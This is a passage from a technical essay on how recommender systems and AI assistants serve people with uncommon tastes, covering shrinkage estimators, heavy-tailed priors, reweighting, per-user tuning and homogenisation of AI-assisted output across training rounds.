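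Even with this much experience, the best strategy beat the simple average of the crowd by only 3 percentage points.

The simple average of the crowd did better until people had experience with about 15 jokes. After that, relying on the ten most similar people, or weighting everyone by similarity, did better. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (2017), a longer version of the work, also reports how many people did best with each strategy. After five jokes, more than four-fifths did best by averaging either everyone or everyone whose tastes correlated positively with their own, compared with a tenth after 75 jokes.

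Similarity takes a long time to become useful because a correlation over a few jokes is very unreliable. If two people's tastes are unrelated, their measured correlation still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 over five jokes, 0.27 over fifteen and 0.12 over 75. Over all 100 jokes, one person's correlations with everyone else typically had a standard deviation of only 0.13. A perfect match after five jokes is therefore probably a coincidence. Averaging over more people reduces the error, and the best number of similar people to consult was about 100 with little experience and about 30 with a lot.

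The right time to switch from the crowd's average to the opinions of similar people also depends on a person's tastes. After 25 jokes, the crowd's average was right more than 70 per cent of the time for the most mainstream people, but less than half the time for people whose tastes ran against the majority's. Some mainstream people gained nothing from looking for similar others even after 75 jokes, because they were about equally similar to everyone. People who differ from most others but have a few close matches should switch earliest.

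A service therefore can't choose one number of ratings at which to stop relying on the majority. The figure of 15 applies to jokes and may be quite different for films. The service also doesn't know at first which newcomers have uncommon tastes, but it can check whether the crowd's average or the opinions of similar people would have better predicted the ratings a person has already given. With 15 ratings, luck would move a strategy's score by about 10 percentage points, so this check could not detect a typical difference of two points, though it might detect someone for whom the crowd is usually wrong.

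The service can also move gradually from average recommendations to personal ones. Shrinkage does this on the same schedule for everyone, so it hurts people with uncommon tastes more while their records are still growing.

### Heavy users with uncommon tastes

Grouping people by activity alone can confuse the effect of having little data with the effect of taste. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, sorted people by both activity and taste. They used records of visits to places on Gowalla and reviews of businesses on Yelp and books on Amazon. "Power" users had more recorded interactions than average. "Niche" users had chosen items that were, on average, less popular than those in the average user's record.

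Some people would be in both the power and niche groups by chance. To find out how many, the researchers repeatedly swapped items between pairs of users, keeping each user's number of items and each item's number of users the same. All three real datasets contained more power-niche users than the shuffled data. This fits the earlier finding that niche film viewers had rated the most films, and it is evidence against the assumption that there is usually little data on people with uncommon tastes.

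If many heavy users have niche tastes, they probably lower the average quality of the active group's recommendations. The gap between active and inactive users could then understate the benefit of more data. A comparison of niche and mainstream users could also understate the disadvantage of an uncommon taste, because the niche users have longer records.

Rahmani and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by grouping people according to the number of popular items in their records. On Last.fm, all six algorithms did better for the fifth of users with the largest number of popular items. Someone with a longer record will usually have more popular items in it, though the researchers treated this grouping as independent of activity. On Epinions, the top fifth averaged 54 interactions, while everyone else averaged 20.

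Liu and colleagues also changed the training of their algorithms so that heavy users and less popular items could count for more. They measured recall, the share of a person's held-out items that appear in the top 20 recommendations. Recall rose by an average of 29 per cent with matrix factorization and by less than 1 per cent with LightGCN, a more accurate model. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best recall from options that included the original weights, so a small gain is weak evidence.

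The change also made the algorithms less likely to rank popular items above the obscure ones that people had chosen. This popularity bias fell by 16 per cent with matrix factorization and by 9 per cent with LightGCN. Recall improved most for niche users, but mainstream users got somewhat less accurate recommendations on the Gowalla and Yelp datasets.

### How much of the gap comes from shrinkage

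Li and colleagues attribute the low-activity gap to training. Many algorithms minimise the total error over recorded interactions, so a customer with 100 purchases counts ten times as much as one with ten. A survey, *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), gives the same explanation, and *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes a training method that does more for inactive users. But on Epinions, the most active 5 per cent of users supplied only 17 per cent of the training data. Although each of them counted for almost four times as much as a less active user, the less active users together supplied the other 83 per cent.

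Poor service could also be a cause of low activity. If Ruth cancels after six films because of bad recommendations, her short history is a result of the poor service, but in the records it will look like the cause. Following newcomers on a live service could show which came first, but these studies used stored records.

When Biega and colleagues hid data, they compared the same people on the same test, and the algorithms learned from the same complete records of other users. Short tests, differences in training weight and people leaving therefore cannot easily explain the 5 to 15 per cent increase in error with three ratings. This makes the increase better evidence of how much a lack of personal data increases error than the much larger gaps between active and inactive users.

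Shrinkage is a response to that lack of data, and on average it narrows the gap. In the worked example, the difference in average squared error between people with one rating and people with sixteen is 0.6 with shrinkage, but would be 3.75 with their raw averages. The result from *Aplaud* also suggests that relying less on other people's data would make the service worse for many low-activity users.

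Shrinkage can explain why some low-activity users get much worse service than others, since its bias is largest for people with uncommon tastes. To test this in a real recommender, researchers could hide the same number of ratings from people with common and uncommon tastes and compare how much accuracy each group loses. In the study closest to this test, Biega and colleagues found that the effect of hiding data on error varied more among people who were less similar to other users, but this does not show that these people lost more accuracy on average.

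## Ways to protect unusual people and what they cost

A service can help people with uncommon tastes by pulling its estimates of their tastes less strongly toward the average, which needs no new data. It can also learn more about them, either by collecting more evidence or by changing how it trains its model. These changes usually give other people less accurate results or require more effort from them, and some of the help goes to people who only look unusual.

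### A cap on the pull

In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed a rule called limited translation, which shrinks estimates as usual but never moves one by more than a fixed amount, k. Koenker and Gu state it for a record x, measured from the population mean, when the error variance is 1 and the variance of people's true values is A:

- if x is within k(A + 1) of the mean, the estimate is x × A/(A + 1)
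- if x is farther away, the estimate is x moved toward the mean by k

The two parts meet at k(A + 1), where ordinary shrinkage would also move the estimate by exactly k.

Suppose A and k are both 1. A record of 1 gives an estimate of 0.5, the same as ordinary shrinkage. A record of 4 gives an estimate of 3, while ordinary shrinkage gives 2.

These variances match those of a subscriber with four ratings in the earlier worked example. The table shows the expected squared error for people according to how many standard deviations their tastes are from the mean.

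| True distance from the mean | Raw estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Limited translation, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.25 | 1.97 |
| Average over everyone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The cap greatly reduces the error for the most extreme people but barely reduces it for someone 2 standard deviations from the mean, who is already more unusual than 95 per cent of subscribers. Only people beyond about 1.9 standard deviations, or about 6 per cent of a bell curve, gain from it, and everyone else gets a slightly worse estimate.

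*Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) gives a formula for the share of shrinkage's average gain that the cap removes. The share depends only on where the cap starts, measured in standard deviations of people's records. With A and k equal to 1, it is 5.7 per cent. Halving k would lower the expected error at a distance of 2 to 1.07, close to that of the raw estimate, but would raise the share lost to 28 per cent.

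Ghosh and colleagues also extend the rule to several measurements at once. They apply the cap to a person's overall distance from the average, so someone who is moderately unusual in several respects can benefit.

The cap also makes estimates worse for people whose records are extreme by luck. If tastes do follow a bell curve, the true values of people with a record of 4 average 2, so the capped estimate of 3 is too high for 92 per cent of them.

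### Priors that allow for exceptional people

Pericchi and Pérez consider the cap clever but ad hoc. They get a similar effect by using priors with heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability and so make it more plausible that someone with an extreme record really is exceptional.

To see how this changes the pull, consider the most probable true value, θ, for someone with record x. At that point, a small step toward the mean would gain as much probability from the prior as it would lose in fit to the record. This gives

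x − θ = v × (the rate at which the logarithm of the prior falls at θ)

where v is the error variance. The left-hand side is the pull. For a normal prior, the rate grows in proportion to the distance from the mean, which is why the pull is the same fraction for everyone. For a double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak and straight sides on a logarithmic scale, the rate is constant. For a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails, the rate rises near the mean and then falls toward zero.

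The table shows the pull when v is 1 and the normal prior has a variance of 1. The other two priors are scaled, as in Pericchi and Pérez, so that all three put half of the population within the same distance of the mean.

| Most probable true value | Pull, normal prior | Pull, double-exponential prior | Pull, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.03 | 0.49 |
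| 10 | 10.00 | 1.03 | 0.20 |

Services use the posterior mean more often than the most probable value, but the two behave alike far from the population mean. There, the double-exponential prior effectively limits how far an estimate is pulled toward the average, while under the Cauchy prior the pull gradually fades as the person's record moves further from the population mean. Near the centre, both priors pull harder than the normal prior, so worse service for people with mild leanings is part of the trade-off.

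A designer could build the double-exponential prior into matrix factorization by penalizing the absolute values of a user's numbers instead of their squares. But this sets many small numbers to exactly zero, which would erase some users' mild tastes.

Pericchi and Pérez tried all three priors on the 1970 baseball data. The table shows the four best and two worst starters.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Normal | Double-exponential | Cauchy | Rest of the season |
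|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.314 | 0.346 |
| Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.296 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Howard | 0.356 | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.282 | 0.222 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.245 | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.200 |

The heavier tails improved the predictions for Clemente, Robinson and Alvis, who really were better or worse than average. They worsened the predictions for Howard and Johnstone, whose good starts were mostly luck, and for Munson, whose bad start was also mostly luck.

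Over all 18 players, the mean squared error fell by 1 per cent with the double-exponential prior and by 5 per cent with the Cauchy prior. Pericchi and Pérez conclude that these priors protect the exceptional player and improve overall accuracy. But for the 17 players other than Clemente, combined squared error rose by about 7 per cent with the double-exponential prior and 6 per cent with the Cauchy prior. Efron and Morris had included Clemente because he was exceptional, so these data are weak evidence that heavier tails improve accuracy in general.

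Pericchi and Pérez also fitted versions that allow for uncertainty about the group's mean and spread. The most accurate one had 7 per cent less error than the original method, but it predicted 0.291 for Clemente, so its advantage came from the other players. Two standard scores for comparing models slightly favoured normal priors. Eighteen records are too few to show how heavy the prior's tails should be, but a service with millions of users could estimate that far better.

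Pericchi and Pérez show that a Cauchy prior gives the same estimates as a normal prior combined with a rule that counts errors about exceptional people as more serious. In their example, an error about someone three standard deviations from the mean counts about four times as much as the same error about someone at the mean, and at four standard deviations it counts about 80 times as much. A designer could therefore choose this method either because they believe exceptional people are fairly common, which can be tested with data on how tastes vary, or because they judge that failing exceptional people is worse, which such data can't test.

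### A bound on the worst expected error

A designer could decide how large an expected error is acceptable for any one person, instead of choosing a cap or a prior. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed this in 1952. Their method finds the estimates with the lowest average error among those that keep everyone's expected error below that limit.

This is equivalent to trusting the prior only partly. Suppose the prior describes most of the population, but a share ε (epsilon) of people could have any true values. The best estimates for the worst such population are also the ones that satisfy the limit. A larger ε corresponds to a stricter limit.

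Statisticians long thought these estimates were very hard to compute, but Koenker and Gu calculate them with modern optimisation software. When the prior is normal, a slightly simplified version of the problem gives exactly the limited translation rule. The full solution follows that rule closely, but it changes more smoothly near the centre and oscillates slightly at the extremes.

Koenker and Gu tested the full solution in simulations with a normal prior and an error variance of 1.

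| Share of people the prior may not describe | Average squared error | Highest expected error for any person | Share of average gain given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary shrinkage) | 0.50 | No limit | None |
| 5% | 0.53 | 1.95 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 1.64 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.36 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.68 | 1.15 | 37% |
| Everyone (raw estimate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | All |

Giving up 5 per cent of the gain limits the worst expected error, which is otherwise unbounded, to about 2, but lowering it from 1.36 to 1.15 means giving up a further 17 per cent. No setting can bring the worst expected error below 1, the level the raw estimate already guarantees. So these rules limit the harm that shrinkage does to an exceptional person, but they don't give that person estimates as accurate as a typical person's.

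The simulations also included a prior estimated from the records. At the 5 per cent setting with 100 people, estimating the prior raised the average error from 0.53 to 0.57 and the worst expected error from 1.95 to 2.06. With 1,000 people, both figures were almost the same as with a known prior, so having to estimate it would matter little to a large service.

Estimating how true values are distributed in the population can also help unusual groups. When half of the people had true values 2 above the mean and half 2 below, shrinking everyone toward the mean gave an average error of 0.80. Using a prior estimated from 1,000 records reduced the error to 0.28, because the prior reflected the two groups and each person's estimate shrank toward the nearer one. This does not work for a single isolated person, because one person contributes too little to the records.

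All of these rules treat an extreme record as a sign of an extreme person, which makes sense if errors are rarely extreme. But Ruth's record could be odd because a guest used her account. Koenker and Gu show that if the errors have heavy tails, the best estimates shrink extreme records more, not less. In one simulation, nine people in ten had a true value of 0, the rest had a true value of 3, and one error in five came from a distribution three times as wide as usual. A method that allowed for such errors lowered the estimates' average error from 0.96 to 0.66. When the errors were normal, the same allowance raised it from 0.35 to 0.42. To choose the right correction, a service has to know whether its unusual records come mostly from unusual people or from unreliable data.

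### Unusual people with ordinary records

Caps and heavy-tailed priors depend on a person's record, so they can't help someone with unusual tastes until that record looks unusual. Before Ruth's first rating, the best estimate for her is the population mean, whether the prior centred there is normal, double-exponential or Cauchy.

A cap helps unusual people little when the system has only one rating from them. In the worked example, the expected squared error for someone two standard deviations from the mean was 2.72 after one rating. A cap that gives up the same 5.7 per cent of the average gain lowers it only to 2.67, because a single rating is so noisy that this person's record would be extreme enough to reach the cap less than a third of the time.

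A stricter cap would mostly benefit people whose ratings are extreme by luck. Among people whose only rating is 4 above the mean, 9 per cent have a true value above 2. The service needs more evidence to tell that 9 per cent from the rest.

### Asking people and trying things out

The most direct way to get evidence is to ask. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the service does, and the earlier example with two pages shows how to calculate whether it is worth asking.

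As before, one subscriber in ten needs the slow-drama page, and both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the service asks subscribers which page they prefer, and both types answer correctly 95 per cent of the time. Let q be the probability, before the answer, that a subscriber needs the slow-drama page, with q at most one half. Without asking, the service shows the popular page and is wrong with probability q. If it follows the answer, it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Asking therefore prevents q − 0.05 wrong pages per subscriber on average. If q is below 0.05, asking prevents none, because the popular page would still be the better choice even for a subscriber who answered "slow drama".

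| Person asked | Chance of being the uncommon type | Wrong pages prevented per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer | 10% | 5 |
| Someone with three net observations for the uncommon type | 47% | 42 |
| Ruth, after her two five-star ratings | 50% | 45 |
| A newcomer, if the type were one in 100 | 1% | 0 |

Asking all newcomers would greatly help the uncommon ones, 95 per cent of whom would get the right page at once. But of every thousand newcomers, 900 would answer a question that could not improve their page, and 45 of them would get the wrong page because they answered incorrectly. Asking only people the service is unsure about, like Ruth, would prevent nine times as many wrong pages per question as asking everyone, but it would miss uncommon people whose early records happen to look ordinary.

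The last row shows that if only one person in 100 wants slow dramas, most "yes" answers come from people of the common type who answered wrongly. For tastes this rare, the service would need to ask a more reliable question, ask repeatedly, or treat failing uncommon people as the worse mistake.

A service can also explore by showing people items it doesn't expect them to like, to see how they respond. Suppose it places one slow drama on each of a subscriber's first eight pages, and each response indicates the right type two times in three. In the earlier calculation, eight such observations reduced wrong pages per thousand subscribers from 100 to 71. For those thousand subscribers, the trials would use 8,000 places, 7,200 of them on pages for people who don't especially like slow dramas.

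If a wrong page is as bad as ten wasted places, the improvement is equivalent to saving 0.29 places per subscriber on every later visit, while the trials waste 7.2 places per subscriber. Each subscriber would have to make about 25 later visits to make up for the trials. The service could waste fewer places by stopping the trials early when the responses are discouraging. Even after all eight trials, 53 of the 100 uncommon people would get the wrong page, and some subscribers would leave before the improvement made up for the wasted places.

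Asking and exploring help only if the model can use the evidence they produce. In the study of data minimization described earlier, matrix factorization ranked films about as well with one of a person's ratings as with all of them, so a longer questionnaire would have helped little. Collecting evidence also reduces privacy, and people with uncommon interests may lose more of it because a rare combination of tastes is easier to trace to one person.

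### More weight for underserved users

A service can also help small groups using the data it already has. Ordinary training minimises the total error, so designers can make errors about some users count for more, as in the reweighting of heavy users with niche tastes described earlier.

In *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation via Cost-sensitive Learning*, Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2023) trained a recommender as usual, measured its accuracy for each user on held-out data, and trained it again with more weight on the users it had served worst. In the strongest version, the worst-served user's errors counted 80 times as much as the best-served user's. The table shows the resulting changes in NDCG.

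| Data | Worst-served fifth | Best-served fifth | Fifth with records least like other users' | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | +3.9% | −1.1% | +3.1% | +0.8% |
| BeerAdvocate beers | +3.0% | −2.5% | −2.9% | −2.5% |
| Amazon digital music | +5.5% | −5.2% | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| Amazon musical instruments | +4.5% | −2.9% | +0.2% | +0.1% |

The worst-served users gained on all four datasets, usually with no loss in overall accuracy. But the researchers formed the first two groups using the ordinary model's scores on the final test, and some of those scores must have been low or high by chance. Part of the gain in the first column and part of the loss in the second could therefore be chance differences that disappeared when they retrained the model. The users whose records least resembled other people's had a clear gain only on MovieLens and lost on BeerAdvocate.

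Li and colleagues also tried giving the most weight to the users with the least similar records. The strongest version lowered accuracy for those users by 1.8 per cent on MovieLens and 5.3 per cent on BeerAdvocate. One possible reason is that heavy weights make a model fit the random errors in a few people's records as well as their tastes. Extra weight also doesn't add information about someone, and few other people's records are similar enough to fill the gaps.

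The method needs a reliable measure of how well the model serves each person. Li and colleagues found that one or two held-out items per user gave very noisy scores, so they required at least 15 interactions from every user, with five each for training, choosing the weights and the final test. This requirement excludes new users.

The problem also arises when companies adapt language models to their users. A reward model predicts which of several answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train or steer the language model. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train reward models on two collections of preferences, each with a majority and one or more minorities. The table shows how often the reward models correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred.

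| Training method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| P-RLHF, an existing way to personalise | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| More weight on minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, the standard model did much worse than guessing for minorities, probably because it applied the majority's preferences to people who wanted the opposite. Extra weight gave minorities better results than P-RLHF in both collections, but on DSP it lowered the majority's results by two percentage points.

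PAFO is designed to avoid this trade-off. It first trains one model on everyone and makes a specialised copy for each minority group. It then trains a single model to match each copy's predictions for its group. The final model needs only a user's identity and history, but training requires group labels. Developers must therefore already know which groups exist, and someone with a rare combination of preferences may not belong to any of them.

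### A model tuned for each user

When a single model serves everyone, its settings are a compromise between people with different tastes. In *Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning*, Zhu and Caverlee (2022) start with a shared model and adjust a copy of it for each user.

The shared model is a neural network trained with extra weight on users whose records are far from the mainstream. When someone visits, the method finds users with similar tastes and trains a copy of the network a little further on their records and the visitor's. To find these users, it first blends each person's record with the average record of similar people, giving the person's own record 70 per cent of the weight. This lets it match people who have watched different films of the same kind.

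Zhu and Caverlee tested the method on films from MovieLens, businesses from Yelp and products from Epinions. The table gives NDCG for the fifth of users with the least mainstream records and the fifth with the most mainstream records.

| Data and users | Ordinary model | Shared model with extra weights | Model tuned for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, least mainstream | 20.9% | 23.2% | 25.5% |
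| MovieLens, most mainstream | 48.3% | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| Yelp, least mainstream | 5.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Yelp, most mainstream | 13.9% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Epinions, least mainstream | 6.0% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| Epinions, most mainstream | 11.4% | 10.8% | 11.5% |

Extra weights alone improved results for the least mainstream users but worsened them for the most mainstream. Tuning for each user improved on the ordinary model for both groups, by 16 to 22 per cent for the least mainstream and by 1 to 3 per cent for the most. Chance is less likely to explain these gains than it was to explain the weighting results, because the researchers grouped people by their records, not their test scores. The most mainstream users still got scores at least 1.6 times as high as the least mainstream on every dataset.

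The main drawback is the computing needed to train a model each time someone visits. Zhu and Caverlee also tested a version that needs less computing. It prepares 100 models in advance, covering a wide range of tastes, and combines their predictions according to how closely each model matches the user. This version kept between 73 and 94 per cent of the gain for the least mainstream users. On MovieLens and Yelp, it also did slightly better than the ordinary model for the most mainstream users.

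It is hard to choose one amount of tuning that suits everyone. On MovieLens, longer tuning kept helping the least mainstream users after it had begun to hurt the most mainstream. Results for the least mainstream users also depended more on how similar someone had to be to count as a neighbour. If the standard is too strict, they have hardly any neighbours, and if it is too loose, their copy of the model learns from people unlike them.

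The service may also misjudge who is unusual. Zhu and Caverlee created 2,000 artificial users, 400 of whom had niche tastes, and used several methods to pick the 400 least mainstream. The best method was right about 73 per cent of those it picked, so more than a quarter of the extra weight would have gone to people who only looked unusual. These mistakes matter less for tuning, since every user gets a tuned copy. But someone whose tastes nobody shares has no useful neighbours, and the service can't find neighbours for a newcomer, who has no record yet.

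## How people adapt to what they are served

The remedies so far assume that people's behaviour is fixed, but people respond to the service they get. Ruth can search for slow dramas by hand, or she can watch what is on the page. If the service makes the second option easier or more attractive, it exerts conformity pressure on her. Conformity pressure is an incentive or influence from the service itself that moves a person's choices or interests toward the majority's. Friends who tease Ruth about her films also push her toward the majority, but that isn't conformity pressure in this sense because it doesn't come from the service.

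### Three routes toward the majority

Ruth may settle for the popular film she is shown by default, even though she knows she would prefer a slow drama, because finding one takes ten minutes and the popular film is good enough. Or she may choose the best film on the page without knowing what else the service has, and the service then records one more subscriber watching popular films. Or she may come to want popular films after watching many of them.

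Her viewing record would look much the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell the routes apart.

| Route | Ruth's own tastes | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Settling for a default | Unchanged | When correcting the default becomes easier, her results move away from it. |
| Choosing from what is offered | Unchanged | When researchers vary the page at random, her choices follow it. When she can easily see the whole catalogue, they return to slow dramas. |
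| Coming to want what is served | Changed | She wants different films than before, and still does after the recommendations stop. |

The first two routes can also occur together, since a film that Ruth accepts to save effort goes into her record like any other.

### The choice between effort and a good match

Castro, Gao and Martin model the first route in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023). Each user wants a piece of work that an AI can produce, such as a news article. Users differ only in θ, which might be the political leaning they want the article to have. Across users, θ follows a bell curve with mean m and variance T, and the AI is given this exact curve.

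The model treats a user's prompts, corrections and edits as a single message about what they want, equal to θ plus a random error with variance v. The AI returns the posterior mean, which lies a fraction B = v/(v + T) of the way from the message to m. A subscriber's ratings are shrunk in the same way, but here the user sets B by choosing how precise to make the message. A user who gives no information has a B of 1 and gets the default, m.

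More precise messages take more effort. Castro and colleagues measure the effort by how much the message reduces uncertainty about the user, and multiply it by a price, c, which is high when the tool is awkward or the user is in a hurry. The user's expected loss is then

B(1 − B)T + B²d² + (c/2) × ln(1/B)

where d is the distance between θ and m, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first two terms are the expected squared error from the earlier sections, written in terms of B. The last term is the effort. It is zero for a user who gives no information, rises by about 0.35c each time B halves, and would be infinite for a user who conveyed θ exactly.

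Users can also do the work alone. They then get exactly what they want, at a fixed cost that is the same for everyone.

### Two thresholds and three groups

Consider a user who has said nothing and is deciding whether to give the AI a little information. Lowering B slightly from 1 reduces the bias term at a rate of 2d². It also adds noise at a rate of T and effort at a rate of c/2. A little information is therefore worth giving only if 2d² is more than T + c/2, or

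d² > T/2 + c/4

This is the lower threshold whenever c is at least as large as T. When c is smaller than T, effort is less burdensome and the lower threshold falls, because a detailed message can be worthwhile for someone who would gain nothing from a vague one. The upper threshold is the distance at which using the AI with the best possible message leaves a person no better or worse off than working alone.

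The table shows the results when T and c are both 1 and working alone costs 1.1. The mismatch is the expected squared distance between what users want and what they get.

| Distance from the mean | What the user does | Mismatch | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | Accepts the default | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
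| 1 | Informs the AI | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | Informs the AI | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2 | Works alone | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

About 61 per cent of users are within 0.87 standard deviations of the average and accept the default. Another 33 per cent, between 0.87 and 1.89, inform the AI, and the 6 per cent beyond 1.89 work alone. If the effort required were a quarter as great, the lower threshold would fall to 0.61, and 46 per cent would still accept the default.

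More unusual users never do better overall, counting both their effort and how closely the result matches what they want. Whatever message an unusual user sends, a more typical user could send an equally precise one with the same effort and get a closer match. The best an unusual user can do with the AI is therefore worse than the best a typical user can do, until both would rather work alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

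But the mismatch is largest for users just below the lower threshold, who find the default barely good enough, rather than for the most unusual users. Below the threshold, everyone gets the same default, so the mismatch grows with distance. Above it, the default would be so far off that people make the effort to correct it, and the mismatch falls. In the example, almost two in five users are more unusual than those with the largest mismatch.

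Someone who looked only at the finished articles could therefore misjudge who carries the most burden. A user two standard deviations from the mean works without the AI and produces exactly what they want, but puts in more effort than anyone who uses it.

### Why the results vary less than the preferences

In the example, people's preferences have a variance of 1, but their outputs would have a variance of about 0.53 if everyone had to use the AI. The 61 per cent who accept the default would all produce the same thing, and shrinkage would pull everyone else's work part of the way toward it. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs always vary less than preferences, and that the variance of outputs falls as effort becomes more burdensome.

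Letting people work without the AI raises the variance to about 0.62, and the 6 per cent who do so account for half of that variance. In simulations by Castro and colleagues where people had this option, the variance first fell as effort became more burdensome, then partly recovered as the most unusual users stopped using the AI.

Many users choose something other than what they want, even though the AI's prior is correct and they know what they will get. They do this because getting a closer match isn't worth the effort.

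### When the outputs become the next prior

The work that people produce with an AI may help train its successor. Castro and colleagues model this by making one round's outputs the AI's prior in the next round. People's preferences stay the same, but the AI now expects them to be closer to the default than they are.

A narrower prior makes it harder for an unusual user to get a good match. Suppose her message has an error variance of 1. With a prior variance of 1, the AI moves the message halfway to the mean. If the prior were a bell curve with a variance of 0.25, the AI would move the same message 80 per cent of the way. To return to halfway, she would have to cut her message's error variance to 0.25, which would raise her effort from 0.35c to 0.80c. She may make up only part of the difference, in which case her output narrows the next prior further.

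The priors lose their bell-curve shape. In the simulations, a large share of outputs sat exactly at the default, and smaller peaks formed on either side because the more unusual users kept sending messages. These peaks then pulled other users' work toward them. The result could be a few standard products instead of one, which would preserve some variety but not match each person's preferences.

Castro and colleagues prove that, when nobody can work alone, the most extreme preferences decide whether all variety disappears:

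- If no preference lies beyond some fixed distance from the mean, every output eventually becomes the default after a finite number of rounds. Even the most unusual user can save only a limited amount by informing the AI, and in time any message precise enough to change the output costs more than that.
- If preferences have no such limit but have a finite variance, some users are always far enough out to keep informing the AI, so the outputs never become identical after a finite number of rounds. Their variance may still shrink toward zero.
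- If extreme preferences are so common that the variance is infinite, the variance of the outputs stays infinite too.

The bell curve belongs to the middle case. Castro and colleagues believe that variety shrinks toward zero there, but they have not proved it. Their simulations can't settle the question because a computer has to cut off the curve somewhere (here, at 4.33 standard deviations), which turns it into the case where collapse is certain.

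### What could keep variety from collapsing

Castro and colleagues prove that if communicating with the AI becomes easier quickly enough, the variance of the outputs can return to that of people's preferences. If it becomes easier too slowly and preferences are limited in range, the outputs can all become identical first. The AI then treats it as certain that everyone wants the default, so messages don't change its output, however easy they are to send. In simulations, making communication easier for the most unusual users was especially effective.

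If people can work without the AI, some variety always remains. As the AI's range narrows, its most unusual users stop using it, and their undistorted work enters the next prior. The AI then serves unusual people better, most of them return, and the narrowing begins again. In the simulations, variety rose and fell in cycles.

Who protects variety by working without the AI depends on who finds that easy. In one simulation, working alone was harder for people with more unusual preferences. Those between about 0.64 and 1.27 standard deviations from the mean kept working alone, while more extreme users mostly stayed with the AI. If the most unusual people lose the skill to work alone, variety can settle at a lower level.

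A developer can also include work that people made without AI in each round of training. In the simulations, replacing 1 per cent of the training data with work from the most extreme 1 per cent of people kept the variance of the outputs at 0.57. Replacing half of the data with work from people near the mean kept it at only 0.05, because the AI already produced such work by default. Even with work from the most extreme people, about 60 per cent of outputs remained at the default.

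Changing the prior directly can also help. In the earlier worked examples, a prior with the population's true spread gave the lowest average error. In this model, when everyone uses the AI, a somewhat wider prior can lower the average loss, because the prior affects only the work of people who send a message, and they are more unusual than the population as a whole. A prior that is too narrow has the opposite effect, making results much worse for unusual users and barely better for typical ones. Castro and colleagues prove the advantage of a wider prior when c is at least 2T, and their calculated examples also show it for smaller c.

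### Assumptions behind these results

The model makes several strong assumptions. Preferences differ in only one respect, and people know theirs exactly. The burden of effort is the same for everyone, and so is the burden of working alone. Users know the AI's prior and can predict how good a match they will get. A real user may not know how far the default is from what they want, or may find out only after seeing some drafts.

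In the model, the AI uses a message's precision only to decide how much weight to give the message, even though only users some distance from the mean send one at all. An AI that also treated a long, specific request as a sign of an unusual user would have a reason to shrink that request less toward the mean, which could reduce the loss of variety.

Castro and colleagues assume that the AI's default output is competent but no better than what users could produce themselves. If it is better, people may accept it for its quality as well as to save effort. An experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), which Castro and colleagues cite, found that AI help could make short stories both more creative and more alike. When that happens, the loss of variety doesn't show that the writers settled for something they liked less.

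The repeated model assumes that the latest outputs replace all earlier training data. Castro and colleagues cite work in which models avoided collapse because developers kept the original human data and added generated data. Whether the proofs of collapse apply therefore depends partly on how companies train their models. The repeated model also assumes that people's preferences never change, so it covers the first route and the feedback from training, but not the third route.

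### Writers who accept suggestions

In an experiment reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people from India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with and without suggestions from an AI with Western defaults. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians, and led the Indians to write in a more Western style.

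Both results fit the model. People far from the default gain less from the AI, because they must either correct its suggestions or accept a worse match. The change in style is also evidence that the suggestions affected the work itself, since the researchers controlled whether people received them.

But the experiment compares two countries, not people with common and uncommon preferences within one population. An Indian writer whose style is typical of India may be far from a Western default, so the pressure on that writer comes from a mismatch between the AI's prior and Indian writers in general. In the model, this corresponds to an AI with the wrong mean, whose default doesn't suit even the most typical users.

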